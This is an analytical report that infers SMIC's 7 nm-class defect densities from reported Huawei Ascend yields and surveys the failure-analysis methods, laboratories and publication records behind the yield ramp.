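This is the Poisson model, the simplest in use. In this model, doubling a die's area squares the yield. A process that yields 80% on a small die yields 64% on one twice as large and 33% on one five times as large. In 2019 TSMC announced that a test chip on its 5 nm process yielded 80% on average, and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* pointed out that a die the size of a phone processor would have a far lower yield.

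Rearranging the formula gives D = −ln(Y) / A. Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C measures about 6.65 cm². A yield of 20% implies 1.61 fatal defects per die on average, or 0.24 per cm², and 40% implies 0.92 per die, or 0.14 per cm².

Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles damages one part of a wafer and spares the rest. The negative binomial model allows for this:

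Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and at very high α the formula approaches the Poisson model. With α = 2, a yield of 20% implies 0.37 defects per cm² and 40% implies 0.17. These densities are higher than the Poisson model gives because many clustered defects fall on dies that other defects have already ruined, so it takes more defects to ruin the same number of dies.

| | Poisson, from 20% | Poisson, from 40% | Clustered, from 20% | Clustered, from 40% |
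|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per cm² | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Yield of a 4.0 cm² die | 38% | 58% | 33% | 55% |
| Yield of a 1.07 cm² die | 77% | 86% | 70% | 84% |

The choice of model raises the inferred defect density by about half at a yield of 20% and by about a quarter at 40%. It has much less effect on predicted yields for dies of other sizes made on the same process. An analyst can say with some confidence that a process yielding 40% on the large Ascend die would yield about 85% on a die the size of the Kirin 9000s (1.07 cm²). Comparing SMIC's defect density with another company's is riskier, because the companies may have used different formulas.

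The formula can also make a guess look like evidence. The analyst Andrew Lu assumed the 80% yield in the first table, along with a die area of 1.69 cm², to estimate how many wafers Huawei would need for 40 million phones. These two assumptions imply 0.13 defects per cm². That is almost the figure that Patel and colleagues heard from their contacts, but it doesn't corroborate theirs, because Lu assumed the yield.

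### How TSMC did at a similar age

TSMC's N7 is the natural comparison because TSMC also made it without EUV machines. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after mass production began. A phone with a chip made on SMIC's N+2 process was on sale in August 2023, so N+2 had been in production for at least six quarters by February 2025. If the 40% yield reported that month is right and counts only perfect dies, N+2 had about 50% more defects per cm² than N7, despite having been in production at least twice as long. Under the clustered model, it had nearly twice as many.

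N7 is a demanding standard, though. TSMC says that the process set company records for how fast defects fell and production grew. TSMC then made manufacturing easier by introducing EUV. Cutress notes that one EUV step can replace four of the older kind, and TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* predicted that N6 would yield better than N7 because it needed fewer masks. SMIC's N+3, by contrast, needs more patterning than N+2.

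The TSMC figures can also be used to check the yield thresholds that journalists quote. Potkin writes that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable. But at 0.09 defects per cm², TSMC itself would have got only 55% on a 6.65 cm² die, and Nvidia made a lot of money from the A100, which has an even larger die and was built on TSMC's 7 nm process. So 70% can't be the minimum yield of perfect dies for chips of this size. The Financial Times gave 60% as the industry standard for chips like the 910C and as Huawei's next target. TechPowerUp's *Huawei Ascend AI Accelerator Production Yields Reportedly "Doubled" in Early 2025* (2025) traces the target to two insiders. A 60% yield implies 0.08 defects per cm², close to the figure of about 0.07 that Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC's N5 and N6, so the target is at least plausible.

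### What else could turn 20% into 40%

A reported yield can double without any improvement in the factory, most easily if the definition of a good die changes. Tom's Hardware says most Ascend chips ship with some of their computing elements switched off. It guessed that the 20% yield reported for the 910B might be the share of perfect dies, and that Huawei could sell many of the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that cores make up 70% of the 6.65 cm² die and that Huawei accepts one faulty core. At 0.24 defects per cm², the chance of no defect outside the cores is 62%, and the chance of at most one defect inside them is 69%. About 43% of the dies could then be sold, although only 20% would be defect-free. Someone who quoted the defect-free share one year and the saleable share the next would report almost exactly the doubling that the Financial Times did.

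Another possibility is that the figures mix dies from two manufacturers. Huawei had millions of TSMC dies in stock. At 0.07 defects per cm², a 6.65 cm² die yields 63%, so equal numbers of such dies and of SMIC dies at 20% would average 41%. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few of the 910B and 910C dies, or even none. If it made none, the reported Ascend yields would have nothing to do with SMIC. McGuire's evidence is that Huawei's chips for 2026 are less powerful than the 910C, which might mean that Huawei can't get enough good dies in China. This is only suggestive, because the 2026 chips also contain 40% less computing silicon. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs. Potkin names SMIC's N+2 as the process, as do Tsai and Li. McGuire's claim is probably too strong,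 but nobody has published the die counts needed to check it.

Packaging losses may explain why Potkin's report gives a yield of 50% for the 910B but 20% for the 910C. The 910C consists of two 910B dies, so the yield per die should be the same. If a factory packaged untested dies in pairs and lost 25% of the packages, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 19%, of the finished chips would work. Factories normally test dies before packaging them, so this match may be a coincidence, and the 910C may require better dies. Still, "910C yield" could mean several things. If the later figure of 40% includes a packaging yield of 75%, the yield of the dies alone was 53%, which implies 0.09 defects per cm², the same as TSMC's N7 after three quarters.

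Both formulas also leave out systematic defects, which recur in the same place because the design or the process is wrong there. If SMIC prints a certain arrangement of wires badly, dies that contain it fail regardless of their size or how clean the factory is. If such faults kill 30% of the dies and random defects cause the remaining losses, a yield of 40% implies only 0.08 random defects per cm². The distinction also matters for forecasts, because fixing those faults would raise the yield from 40% to 57%.

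Depending on which of these readings is right, the reported 40% yield implies about 0.08 to 0.17 defects per cm². The low end matches TSMC's defect density, and the high end is twice that.

### Huawei's smaller dies

Huawei's designs are a clue to SMIC's yields that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The Ascend 950 has two computing dies, like the 910C, but each measures about 400 mm² instead of 665 mm². Epoch AI attributes the smaller size to SMIC's yields.

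A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies (Morgan Stanley counted 78 for the 910B) or 143 of the smaller. At 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer of larger dies gives 32 perfect ones, enough for 16 chips, and a wafer of smaller dies gives 82, enough for 41. If the smaller dies had yielded no better than the larger ones, they would have been enough for only about 29 chips. The drawback of smaller dies is a weaker chip, which a company with a high yield would have less reason to accept.

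This calculation uses N+2's defect density, but the 950 is probably made on N+3, for which no such figure exists. TechInsights' doubts in March 2026 about data-centre chips on N+3 may well be justified for a 665 mm² die. A 400 mm² die could tolerate a higher defect density. N+3 could have 0.23 defects per cm², about as many as the lower Ascend figure implies for N+2 in early 2024, and still reach the 40% yield at which the Ascend line reportedly turned a profit. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could bring Chinese AI chips to reasonable yields.

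Production estimates make the lowest yield claimed for N+3 look doubtful. If the 30% forecast for the "5 nm" process referred to a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 cm², it implies 0.86 defects per cm². At that density only 3% of the 950's dies would be perfect, and making Epoch AI's estimated 1.07 million chips for 2026 from perfect dies alone would take about 39,000 wafers a month. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month across all its most advanced processes in 2026, and expected Ascend to need only a small part of it. This check is fairly independent because Epoch AI based its estimate on memory supply, not yields. Either N+3 does better than the 30% forecast, or Huawei is selling a great many dies with parts switched off.

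### How fast SMIC learned

If the Financial Times report is accurate, SMIC cut its defect density by 43% in a year, from 0.24 to 0.14 per cm². Under the clustered model, the reduction is 53%. Either would be respectable progress for a company under sanctions.

The other reports do not fit this curve. Patel and colleagues' contacts put the defect density at 0.14 as early as September 2023, before the supposed improvement had begun. Potkin's source put the 910C's yield at 20% in November 2024, only three months before the Financial Times put it at nearly 40%. Morgan Stanley's 30% for 2025 would mean that the defect density then rose to 0.18. The sources were probably counting different things, although defect densities do sometimes rise for a while, for instance when a factory starts using new production lines.

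The improvement is more credible than any particular rate. Between 2022 and 2026 SMIC went from making a bitcoin miner chip to making phone processors and then, probably, millions of 400 mm² AI dies. It could have done some of this by processing more wafers and discarding more dies, but probably not all of it, particularly given the extra steps in N+3.

Even an exact and trustworthy yield figure would not show what caused an improvement. The Financial Times figures imply that the average number of fatal defects per 910C die fell from 1.6 to 0.9. SMIC could have achieved this by replacing a machine that shed particles, hiring an engineer who had solved the same problem at TSMC, or cutting open failed dies until somebody found a badly filled contact. The yield would have risen by the same amount in each case, but only the last requires a laboratory that can take apart a 7 nm-class chip.

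## Working out which laboratory work a 7 nm-class yield ramp requires

A factory can find some defects without taking a chip apart. Following one failing die from the electrical test to the process change that prevents the same failure in later dies helps show which defects it can't find that way.

The most useful public account of this work is a roadmap by the Electronic Device Failure Analysis Society. The society set up a committee to write it in 2020, and more than 50 experts from over 30 companies contribute to it (Narang, *International Roadmap for Failure Analysis*, EDFA Magazine, 2025). Zhang, an Nvidia engineer who summarised part of the roadmap for EDFA Magazine in 2023, divides the analysis of a die into two steps. Engineers first use software, testers and optical instruments to narrow down the faulty area. They then find the defective structure within it, measure and image it,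 and work out what caused the failure.

Many of the difficulties in the roadmap concern chips at 3 nm and below, with power wiring on the back or gates that surround the channel. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 have fins and conventional wiring, so SMIC has needed roughly the methods that TSMC needed when it began making 7 nm chips in 2018, not the ones that laboratories are struggling to develop today.

### Scan diagnosis

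A wafer tester presses needles onto a die's contact pads, sends in signals and compares the output with that of a good die. It can't directly observe the billions of transistors inside, so designers link the chip's flip-flops, small circuits that each hold one bit, into long chains. The tester shifts known bits along the chains, lets the logic between the flip-flops run for a clock cycle and shifts the results out. A wrong bit usually means something failed in the logic feeding that flip-flop.

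Scan diagnosis is software that works back from the wrong bits to the likely defect:

1. It collects the wrong bits from every test pattern that failed.
2. It traces the circuit backwards from each wrong bit and keeps the wires and gates that could explain the errors.
3. It simulates a fault at each remaining candidate and drops those that would have produced different errors. Oberai and Yuan (2018), in *Efficient Fault Localization and Failure Analysis Techniques for Improving IC Yield*, list the usual assumptions: a signal stuck at 0 or 1, a short between two wires, a broken wire, or a signal that arrives late.
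4. It looks up the surviving candidates in the layout and gives their coordinates.

The resulting list varies a lot in length. Limbecker, Wu and colleagues, writing in EDFA Magazine (2026), describe a failure at GlobalFoundries' Dresden factory for which scan diagnosis narrowed the search to an area of 10 by 10 µm. An Ascend 910C die has room for more than six million squares of that size, but on N+2 one such square would still contain about 9,000 transistors. Cortez and Jothi, in *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*, warn that some failures have hundreds of candidates.

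All four steps depend on design data. The first needs the test patterns and the expected results, the second and third need the circuit description, and the fourth needs the layout. Designers also compress their test patterns in the software vendor's proprietary formats, so the patterns and the diagnosis software normally have to come from the same vendor. SMIC can't diagnose a Kirin this way unless HiSilicon supplies the files or runs the software itself. HiSilicon wouldn't have to hand over the whole design, though. Oberai and Yuan describe a function that exports only the part of a layout that an outside laboratory needs to navigate the suspect area.

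Compression also makes defects harder to locate, because it merges the output of many chains into a few signals, so a wrong bit at the pads could have come from several places. Endrinal and Goh, in their part of the roadmap in EDFA Magazine, say that this can significantly reduce the accuracy of diagnosis. The defect may also be in a chain itself, which corrupts the bits the tester shifts through it. A conference report published by ASM International, the society's parent organisation, says that chain failures make up a huge share of early failures, and that cutting open chips on the basis of diagnosis alone has a poor success rate.

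Fins introduced a new kind of partial transistor failure. If a transistor has two fins and one is broken, it still switches, but with about half the current. The chip may then pass a slow test and fail a fast one, which gives diagnostic software much less information than a signal stuck at 0 would. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, report a rise in these subtle defects and marginal timing failures as manufacturing tolerances have tightened.

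Some chips have faults that cannot be reproduced at will. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) examines chips that operators removed from data centres because they made errors. The operators sent fewer than a tenth of these to the vendors, chosen because they seemed worth a closer look. The vendors had the design data but could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips they received. Some of these were probably good chips from machines in which nobody could tell which chip was at fault. The rest were faulty chips that had passed the factory's tests, so they are a harder sample to diagnose than dies that fail on the wafer.

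### Looking for a common cause

A factory with a 40% yield has thousands of dead dies but can closely examine only a few. Cheng, Tian and Reddy (2017) argue in *Volume diagnosis data mining* that the speed of a yield ramp depends mostly on how quickly engineers find and fix systematic (recurring) defects. They consider it increasingly infeasible to find these defects by cutting open large numbers of dies. Engineers instead use statistical software to find suspects that appear unusually often in the candidate lists from many failing dies.

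Suppose that scan diagnosis gives 20 candidates for each of 1,000 failing dies, and that one particular arrangement of wires accounts for 0.1% of the places where a candidate could be. By chance, that arrangement would appear in about 2% of the lists, or 20 of them. If it appears in 150, it probably caused about 130 of the failures. A single list could not have revealed this, because it does not distinguish the true cause from the other 19 candidates.

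The software ranks likely causes and lists a few dies worth cutting open. It identifies a type of structure rather than a spot on the die, so its resolution can't be stated in nanometres. Sometimes engineers can skip the laboratory. For instance, a ring of failures near the edge of every wafer may lead them to a faulty etching machine. More often, they suspect which type of structure is at fault but still need to see what is wrong with it.

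Finer processes have made these statistics more valuable. *Combining Volume Scan Diagnosis and Dynamic FA for Precise Isolation* (2017) reports that defects tied to particular layouts were increasingly replacing random particles as the main cause of failure. SMIC's multi-patterning probably adds to these layout-related defects, since a misplaced cut will tend to damage the same tightly spaced features on die after die. Cortez and Jothi say that teams working at 7 nm-class nodes find the main causes faster when they feed laboratory findings back into the statistics. But they give no figures, and the software they describe belongs to Synopsys, which sells chip-design tools.

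### Optical fault localization

Engineers next narrow the suspect area from several micrometres to a fraction of a micrometre. Metal wiring covers the front of the die, so they thin the silicon and look through the back with infrared light that passes through silicon. They power the die and repeat the failing test while an instrument monitors it or scans it with a laser. This produces an image with one or more bright spots, which they overlay on the chip's layout.

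In photon emission microscopy, a sensitive camera picks up the faint glow of transistors that are conducting when they shouldn't be. Another method warms the wiring with a laser and records how the current changes, because a short or a constricted wire responds unusually. For chips that fail only under certain conditions, engineers can set the voltage or clock speed so that the chip barely passes or barely fails, then find the places where the laser changes the result. Karunanithi and colleagues at AMD report in EDFA Magazine that this can take millions of test runs. A million runs take 17 minutes if each lasts a millisecond, but 28 hours if each lasts a tenth of a second.

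Light can resolve details of about λ / (2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA is the lens's numerical aperture. The glow from recent transistors has a wavelength of 1,200 nm or more, and a lens in direct contact with the silicon can reach a numerical aperture of about 2.5, so the resolution is about 240 nm at best. Endrinal and Goh's roadmap summary has the same figure for photon emission. A square 240 nm wide would contain about five transistors on N+2. Kirby and Gu put the practical limit for optical methods at hundreds of nanometres, and a square 500 nm wide would contain 23 transistors.

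Smaller transistors crowd together inside one spot. They also run at lower voltages, so they glow more faintly and at longer wavelengths, which makes the resolution worse. Visible light at 500 to 700 nm would be sharper, but silicon absorbs it. According to the roadmap's section on laser methods in EDFA Magazine, engineers must thin the sample to less than 5 µm to use visible light, which is risky, and today's very regular layouts make it harder to line up the image with the design. An alignment error of 100 nm would point to the wrong wire.

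Even a sharp emission spot can be away from the defect. When a wire breaks, the transistors at its far end lose their input signal and may drift into a half-on state and glow, perhaps many micrometres from the break. In *Electrical Probing Role in 14nm SOI Microprocessor Failure Analysis*, Le, McGinnis and colleagues (2020) compared the emission sites on 102 microprocessor modules, made on a 14 nm FinFET process, with the locations of the defects. The two did not necessarily coincide, which lowers the success rate of engineers who simply cut where the chip glows. They also found that far more defects had become invisible in a scanning electron microscope since FinFETs were introduced. They recommend electrical probing before cutting.

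Huawei's stacked Kirin 9050 Pro is harder to examine than the company's earlier processors because one die can block the view of the other. The chip's makers have a strong reason to find faults in both dies before bonding them.

### Electron beams and nanoprobing

Kirby and Gu say electron-beam probing has ten times the resolution of optical methods, enough to narrow a fault to tens of nanometres or a few transistors. They work for Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the instruments, but the physics supports their claim, since an electron beam can resolve much finer detail than infrared light.

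Engineers first strip away the upper wiring with a focused beam of xenon ions, stopping at the layer they want to examine. They then scan the exposed metal with an electron beam. Wires that can drain away the beam's charge look different from wires that can't, so a broken wire may change brightness at the break. This is called voltage contrast. In related methods, engineers place a needle on the wire and measure the current the beam produces in it.

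In nanoprobing, engineers expose the metal contacts of the suspect transistors and lower very fine needles onto them, up to eight at once in a current Thermo Fisher machine. They measure how much current flows at each voltage to identify the fault in a single transistor or connection, such as a gate that leaks or a contact with too much resistance. The microscopist then knows where to cut and what to look for.

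Contacts on a 7 nm-class chip are tens of nanometres apart, so several needles have to fit into a space that once held one. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* states that nanoprobing raises the success rate of physical analysis from under 5% to over 90% on the most advanced logic chips, whereas older chips passed 90% without it. It gives no data for these percentages, which describe processes newer than N+2. *Nanoprobing and EBAC for Improving Failure Analysis Success Rates* (2018) is better evidence for SMIC's generation. It presents three subtle defects from a process beyond 14 nm that engineers might well have missed without nanoprobing or the current-measuring method. Nanoprobing works at SMIC's dimensions, since TechInsights has published electrical measurements of single transistors from the Kirin 9000s.

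Laboratories now use much the same sequence on far smaller transistors. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026), an October conference paper, describes three cases on a 2 nm process, one of them in a chain of 100 identical logic gates. In these cases, engineers used photon emission, nanoprobing and voltage contrast to find the fault before cutting through it. The paper concludes that optical methods alone no longer have the resolution needed for such chips.

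### Cross-sectioning and transmission electron microscopy

Once engineers know roughly where the defect is, they cut into the chip with a focused ion beam and photograph the exposed face with a scanning electron microscope, then shave off a little more and repeat. Limbecker and colleagues say the area to search is normally no larger than 15 by 15 µm. The operator has to choose the direction of the cut without knowing which layer contains the defect, and may miss it by choosing wrongly.

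In the Dresden case, the team had a machine cut through the whole 10 by 10 µm area in slices 5 nm thick. This took 15.5 hours and produced about 1,700 pairs of images, which showed a broken wire in the lowest main metal layer. An operator working by hand would have needed two or three hours, but the machine could run overnight. The team also tried five ways of finding the defect automatically, mostly by comparing the images with the design. None was reliable without a lot of human help, because real wires differ from the design in so many harmless ways that the break did not stand out.

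The images had a pixel size of 5 nm. Neighbouring M0 wires on SMIC's N+3 are about 10 nm apart, so the gap would be about two pixels wide, and a sliver of metal bridging it could easily escape notice. Zhang's roadmap summary in EDFA Magazine concludes that the scanning electron microscopes and ion-beam machines of 2023 could no longer resolve small features on advanced chips.

For each of these defects, engineers cut out a thin slice containing it and examine the slice with a transmission electron microscope, which can show individual rows of atoms. By mapping the elements in the slice, they can tell a leftover film of insulator from a void or a speck of tungsten. Kirby and Gu expect a modern laboratory to analyse five to ten slices an hour.

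The slice is hard to prepare because the fins are so close together. They are 32 nm apart on N+3, so if a slice cut parallel to them is much thicker than 30 nm, it may contain two fins, and their images will overlap. The roadmap calls for slices thinner than 30 nm with minimal damage from the ion beam. A cut that is 20 nm off may remove the defect before anyone has seen it, and no other sample will contain the same defect. Newer transistors are even more demanding. Antoniou and Foran estimate in the roadmap's section on future needs, in EDFA Magazine, that engineers will have to analyse a cube 50 nm on a side at atomic resolution. Such a cube contains about six million atoms in solid silicon.

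### The change on the production line

Chip factories rarely publish accounts of how they fixed a particular fault, but physicists building a particle detector published one after investigating why a chip they had ordered failed. *A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis* (2026) covers prototype sensors for the ALICE experiment at CERN, made with a custom set of metal layers. All 20 wafers the team tested had short circuits.

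The team measured the electrical resistance of the sensors, raised the power gradually and watched for hot spots with a thermal camera. They compared the hot spots with the layout and traced the shorts to the top two copper layers, which a cross-section confirmed. The foundry then changed its process and issued new design rules to keep the fault out of later chips. As a stopgap, the physicists burned away 89% of the shorts with a large enough current, although some came back.

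These features were coarse by the standards of a 7 nm-class chip, and a thermal camera could find the faults. The sequence would be the same for a badly filled contact in a Kirin chip. SMIC would adjust the cleaning, deposition or etching step that left the contact incomplete, process more wafers and check whether that type of failure had become less common.

The time it takes to process a wafer limits how often a factory can repeat the cycle. With twelve weeks of processing and two of analysis, a factory can complete between three and four rounds a year. If the analysis takes eight weeks, it can complete two or three. Factories work on many problems at once, so overall yield improves more smoothly than it would if they handled one problem at a time, but a slow laboratory delays every fix that depends on it.

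### What reduces the need for a laboratory

Factories inspect wafers throughout production. Optical and electron-beam machines image a newly made layer and compare each die with its neighbours. They catch particles, scratches and badly printed patterns within hours, while an electrical tester would find the damage only weeks later. But they can miss defects that lie under the surface or alter electrical behaviour without changing the shape much. Kirby and Gu report that electrical tests are catching more defects despite comprehensive inspection during manufacturing.

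Foundries also build test structures, simple circuits used only to detect manufacturing defects. One is a chain of a million vias, the vertical connections between metal layers. If current flows from end to end, every via works. If 10% of such chains are broken, about one via in ten million has failed, and a chip with a billion vias would have around a hundred bad ones. The foundry can measure a chain as soon as it has finished the relevant layers, and it needs no design data from a customer because the chain is its own design. It learns how often vias fail, but it still has to cut open a failed via to find out why.

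Memory is the most helpful of these aids. Every memory cell has an address, so a tester can write to each cell, read it back and map the failures. One dead cell suggests a fault in a transistor or contact, while a dead row or column suggests a broken wire. A cell on a 7 nm-class process covers roughly 0.03 µm², so the map narrows the search to an area about 3,000 times smaller than the 10 by 10 µm square in Dresden, without a microscope. This is one reason foundries like to develop new processes on memory test chips. But memory contains few of the irregular wiring patterns found in logic, so a process that makes good memory can still fail on a processor.

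These aids mostly replace the search for the defect, and the laboratory usually still has to examine it. The Dresden factory has all of these aids and works on older, easier processes than SMIC's N+2. Limbecker and colleagues report that its laboratory still analyses hundreds of shorts and leaks and several thousand memory and logic failures a year. At two and a half hours each, 3,000 manual cross-sections would keep one machine busy around the clock for ten months. The company competes on cost and still pays for this work, which is stronger evidence that the work is valuable than any equipment maker's claim.

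### What SMIC could not have done without

SMIC could, in principle, have skipped this work and tried one change after another until the yield rose. Factories do run such trials by splitting a batch of wafers between an old recipe and a new one. But a single cause of failure may lower yield by only a few percentage points. With 78 dies on a wafer and a yield near 40%, it would take about 27 wafers on each recipe to distinguish a gain of three points from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors. Differences between wafers would raise that number. Trials are a good way to confirm a suspected cause, but using them to find one would be very expensive because a 7 nm-class process has hundreds of steps, most of them with several settings.

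| Work | Grade for a new 7 nm-class process | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan diagnosis | Necessary for logic chips in volume, less so at the start | Memory arrays and test structures |
| Statistics over many dies | Very useful | Cutting open many more dies |
| Fault localization | Close to indispensable | Cell addresses, but only for memory |
| Nanoprobing | Hard to avoid for faults inside transistors | Voltage contrast and extra slices, in some cases |
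| Cross-sectioning and electron microscopy | Close to indispensable | Another organisation's findings |
| Circuit edit | Unnecessary for yield | New masks |

These grades assume that SMIC had no outside help. If Hua Hong has licensed SMIC's process, it would need less of each kind of laboratory work.

Some of SMIC's gains could also have come from fixing coarse defects like the ones in the ALICE sensors, which take little skill to find. But SMIC was already making 14 nm chips before it began N+1, so the wide upper wires would have been the most familiar part of the job. The new risks were in the fins, contacts and multi-patterned lower wires, where a defect may be only a few nanometres across. Somebody therefore almost certainly found such defects in SMIC's chips and cut through them. The third claim in the argument looks strong if it covers only this localization and cross-sectioning, but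 it doesn't follow that the same people could rewire a finished chip.

### Circuit edit

Designers use circuit edit to check their own work, which is a different job from raising yield. It changes the wiring of one chip but not the factory's process, so a defect caused by the process will come back on the next wafer. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, notes that wiring mistakes and logic errors still get into finished chips despite automated checking. Circuit edit has been a critical step in debugging products at Intel since 1989, according to Tan, Hallstein and colleagues in *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*. Intel's engineers use it to get past bugs that block further testing, try out design changes and make samples.

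The operator usually works from the back of the chip. After thinning the silicon, they align the machine with the chip's layout and dig a trench towards the target. They then cut a wire with the ion beam, or use the beam with a gas to deposit a new strip of metal, and insulate the exposed parts. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) describes a 12 nm chip in which an overly strong signal caused a timing error. Engineers cut away half of the transistor area driving the signal. The error disappeared, and the result agreed well with the planned mask change.

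In a 2023 guide to circuit edit for EDFA Magazine, Akerson advises beginners to get the correct layout files and plan the work with the circuit's designer, who knows which wires are safe to cut. Akerson adds that even experts sometimes fail.

The main limit on circuit edit is size. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports that the company's machines could make holes as small as 100 by 100 nm, and up to 20 times as deep as they are wide. On SMIC's N+3, a hole that wide would span three of the lowest wires, so operators have to find a place with enough room, or enter through a larger opening and work in stages. EAG acknowledges that many experts considered circuit edit infeasible below 20 nm, but reports that it has done the work at 7 nm for customers developing new chips. EAG sells the service, so it has reason to present the technique favourably. Its report is still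 good evidence that edits are possible at 7 nm, but it doesn't show that they are possible everywhere on a chip.

The alternative to circuit edit is to correct the masks and make new wafers. EAG says this costs $5 million to $10 million and takes six to eight weeks, while an edit costs thousands of dollars at most and takes hours. Huawei could easily afford new masks and wafers. The delay and the use of SMIC's scarce production capacity would be bigger problems, so HiSilicon has at least as much reason as other designers to want circuit edit. HiSilicon could still have brought every Kirin and Ascend chip to market without circuit edit.

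There appears to be no public evidence that Huawei has used circuit edit on a 7 nm-class chip, though the service is available in China. *苏试宜特(上海)检测技术股份有限公司*, a profile of a Shanghai testing company by the trade association SEMI, lists circuit edit first among the company's services and includes chip designers among its customers. It does not name those customers or state how small a feature the company can edit. Other large designers do this work themselves. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents work by Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, on editing advanced chips from the back.

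Companies seldom announce how they debug their products, so Huawei's silence about circuit editing is only weak evidence that it doesn't do it. HiSilicon probably edits circuits on some of its chips, since the technique is so common among its peers. It is much less certain that HiSilicon can do this at the lowest wiring layers of N+2 or N+3 chips, and SMIC's yields don't show whether it can.

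## Finding out who did the analysis and where

Somebody cut through defects in SMIC's 7 nm-class chips, but we can't tell from a yield figure who did it or in which country. Conference programmes are the best first-hand evidence, because engineers who present a method give their names and usually their employer. The two main conferences for failure analysts are ISTFA, which ASM International runs, mostly in the United States, and IPFA, which the engineering association IEEE runs in Asia. A third, the China Semiconductor Technology International Conference (CSTIC) in Shanghai, covers chipmaking in general.

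### SMIC's laboratories

SMIC's engineers were finding almost invisible defects more than a decade before N+1. *A Transistor Level Failure Analysis Via Nano- Probing and Junction Stain TEM* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2009) describes faulty memory cells from the 65 nm generation. Its authors all worked for SMIC, most of them in Beijing. They measured the suspect transistors by nanoprobing, then examined a stained slice in a transmission electron microscope. They needed the stain because the fault lay in the doping, the small number of foreign atoms that control how silicon conducts. Ordinary images barely show these atoms, but a chemical stain attacks silicon at different rates depending on its doping. The transistors lacked a lightly doped region beside the gate because of an inconspicuous defect in the spacer, the insulating wall next to the gate.

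Engineers would look for a faulty transistor on N+2 in much the same order, but on a smaller scale. Gates on N+2 repeat every 63 nm, compared with roughly 200 nm on a typical 65 nm process. The paper therefore shows that SMIC knew the method, but not that SMIC could apply it to fins.

Two speaker pages from ISTFA show that the work continued. ASM International's *Ms. May Yang* lists her as an engineer in SMIC's "Analysis Lab" at 18 Wenchang Avenue, Beijing. One of her papers again combines nanoprobing with staining, to explain why transistors were switching at the wrong voltage. Others cover opening packages and photon emission from running chips. ASM International's *Mrs. Shuqing Duan* (2014) lists her as an engineer at SMIC in Shanghai, with three papers that year on preparing slices for the electron microscope. One was about structures that overlap in the image, a problem that became much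 worse once chips had fins 32 nm apart.

Eight years later, IEEE's *2022 China Semiconductor Technology International Conference* (2022) gave Duan's address, 18 Zhangjiang Road, as that of SMIC's Technology R&D Center, whose staff had written a paper on memory cells built with FinFETs. SMIC therefore had people who could prepare difficult slices at the site where it later developed FinFET processes. They may have left by then, but SMIC would have needed people with the same skills for its 14 nm chips.

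This is good evidence that SMIC had its own laboratories in both cities. The evidence that those laboratories could analyse 7 nm-class defects is indirect, because no title or published summary of these failure-analysis papers mentions a process finer than 65 nm.

### HiSilicon's half of the work

HiSilicon has the design data that scan diagnosis needs, and its staff were using the technique in production by 2017. ASM International's *Mr. Hao Shen* (2017) lists a paper by a HiSilicon engineer in Shanghai about using scan diagnosis and data mining in electrical failure analysis for a "production yield ramp". *Application of Data Mining Based Scan Diagnosis Yield Analysis in a Foundry* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a foundry and a design company could share this work. Their method combined two kinds of evidence from large numbers of failing dies: the locations of suspected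 defects, and the results of root cause deconvolution, an algorithm that uses a Bayesian network (a model of which causes make which observations likely) to infer the underlying causes from many ambiguous diagnoses.

The summary does not name the foundry. TSMC made HiSilicon's most advanced chips at the time, so HiSilicon's engineers probably learned much of this on wafers made in Taiwan. They would have kept the skill when Huawei moved its orders to SMIC. A design firm with several years' practice diagnosing another foundry's FinFET chips would have been a great help to SMIC, which had only recently begun making its own.

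HiSilicon also took part in the physical side of the work. The programme for the 2018 IPFA conference in Singapore (IEEE, 2018) includes a poster by one author from Huawei and eleven from HiSilicon. It deals with a short circuit in the M1 layer of a stacked chip, eight years before the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro. M1 is among the finest wiring on any process, but the title doesn't identify the process or whose microscope the team used. A design company can direct an investigation while its foundry or a contractor cuts the chip.

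A more recent but weaker lead is a paper in the IPFA contents list in IEEE (2023) on mapping electric fields inside a sample at the nanometre scale. The method scans a fine electron beam across a thin slice and records the pattern of scattered electrons at every point. Small deflections of the beam reveal the fields. The last of the paper's ten authors is Heng Liao, which is also the name of a HiSilicon chip architect who has presented the design of Huawei's AI processors. The list does not give the authors' employers. If this is the same person, somebody close to HiSilicon had access in 2023 to electron microscopy well beyond what most yield work needs.

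### Whether sanctions reduced publication

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. If the companies then decided to keep their methods secret, they should have published fewer papers. CSTIC is the best place to check, because its lists of papers for several years include authors' employers.

IEEE's *2019 China Semiconductor Technology International Conference* (2019) has at least nine papers with authors from SMIC or its subsidiaries. The *2020 China Semiconductor Technology International Conference* (2020) has at least two, and the 2022 volume has at least seventeen. SMIC's listing came between the 2020 and 2022 conferences. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 conference and may be one reason for the dip. SMIC clearly did not stop publishing in 2021.

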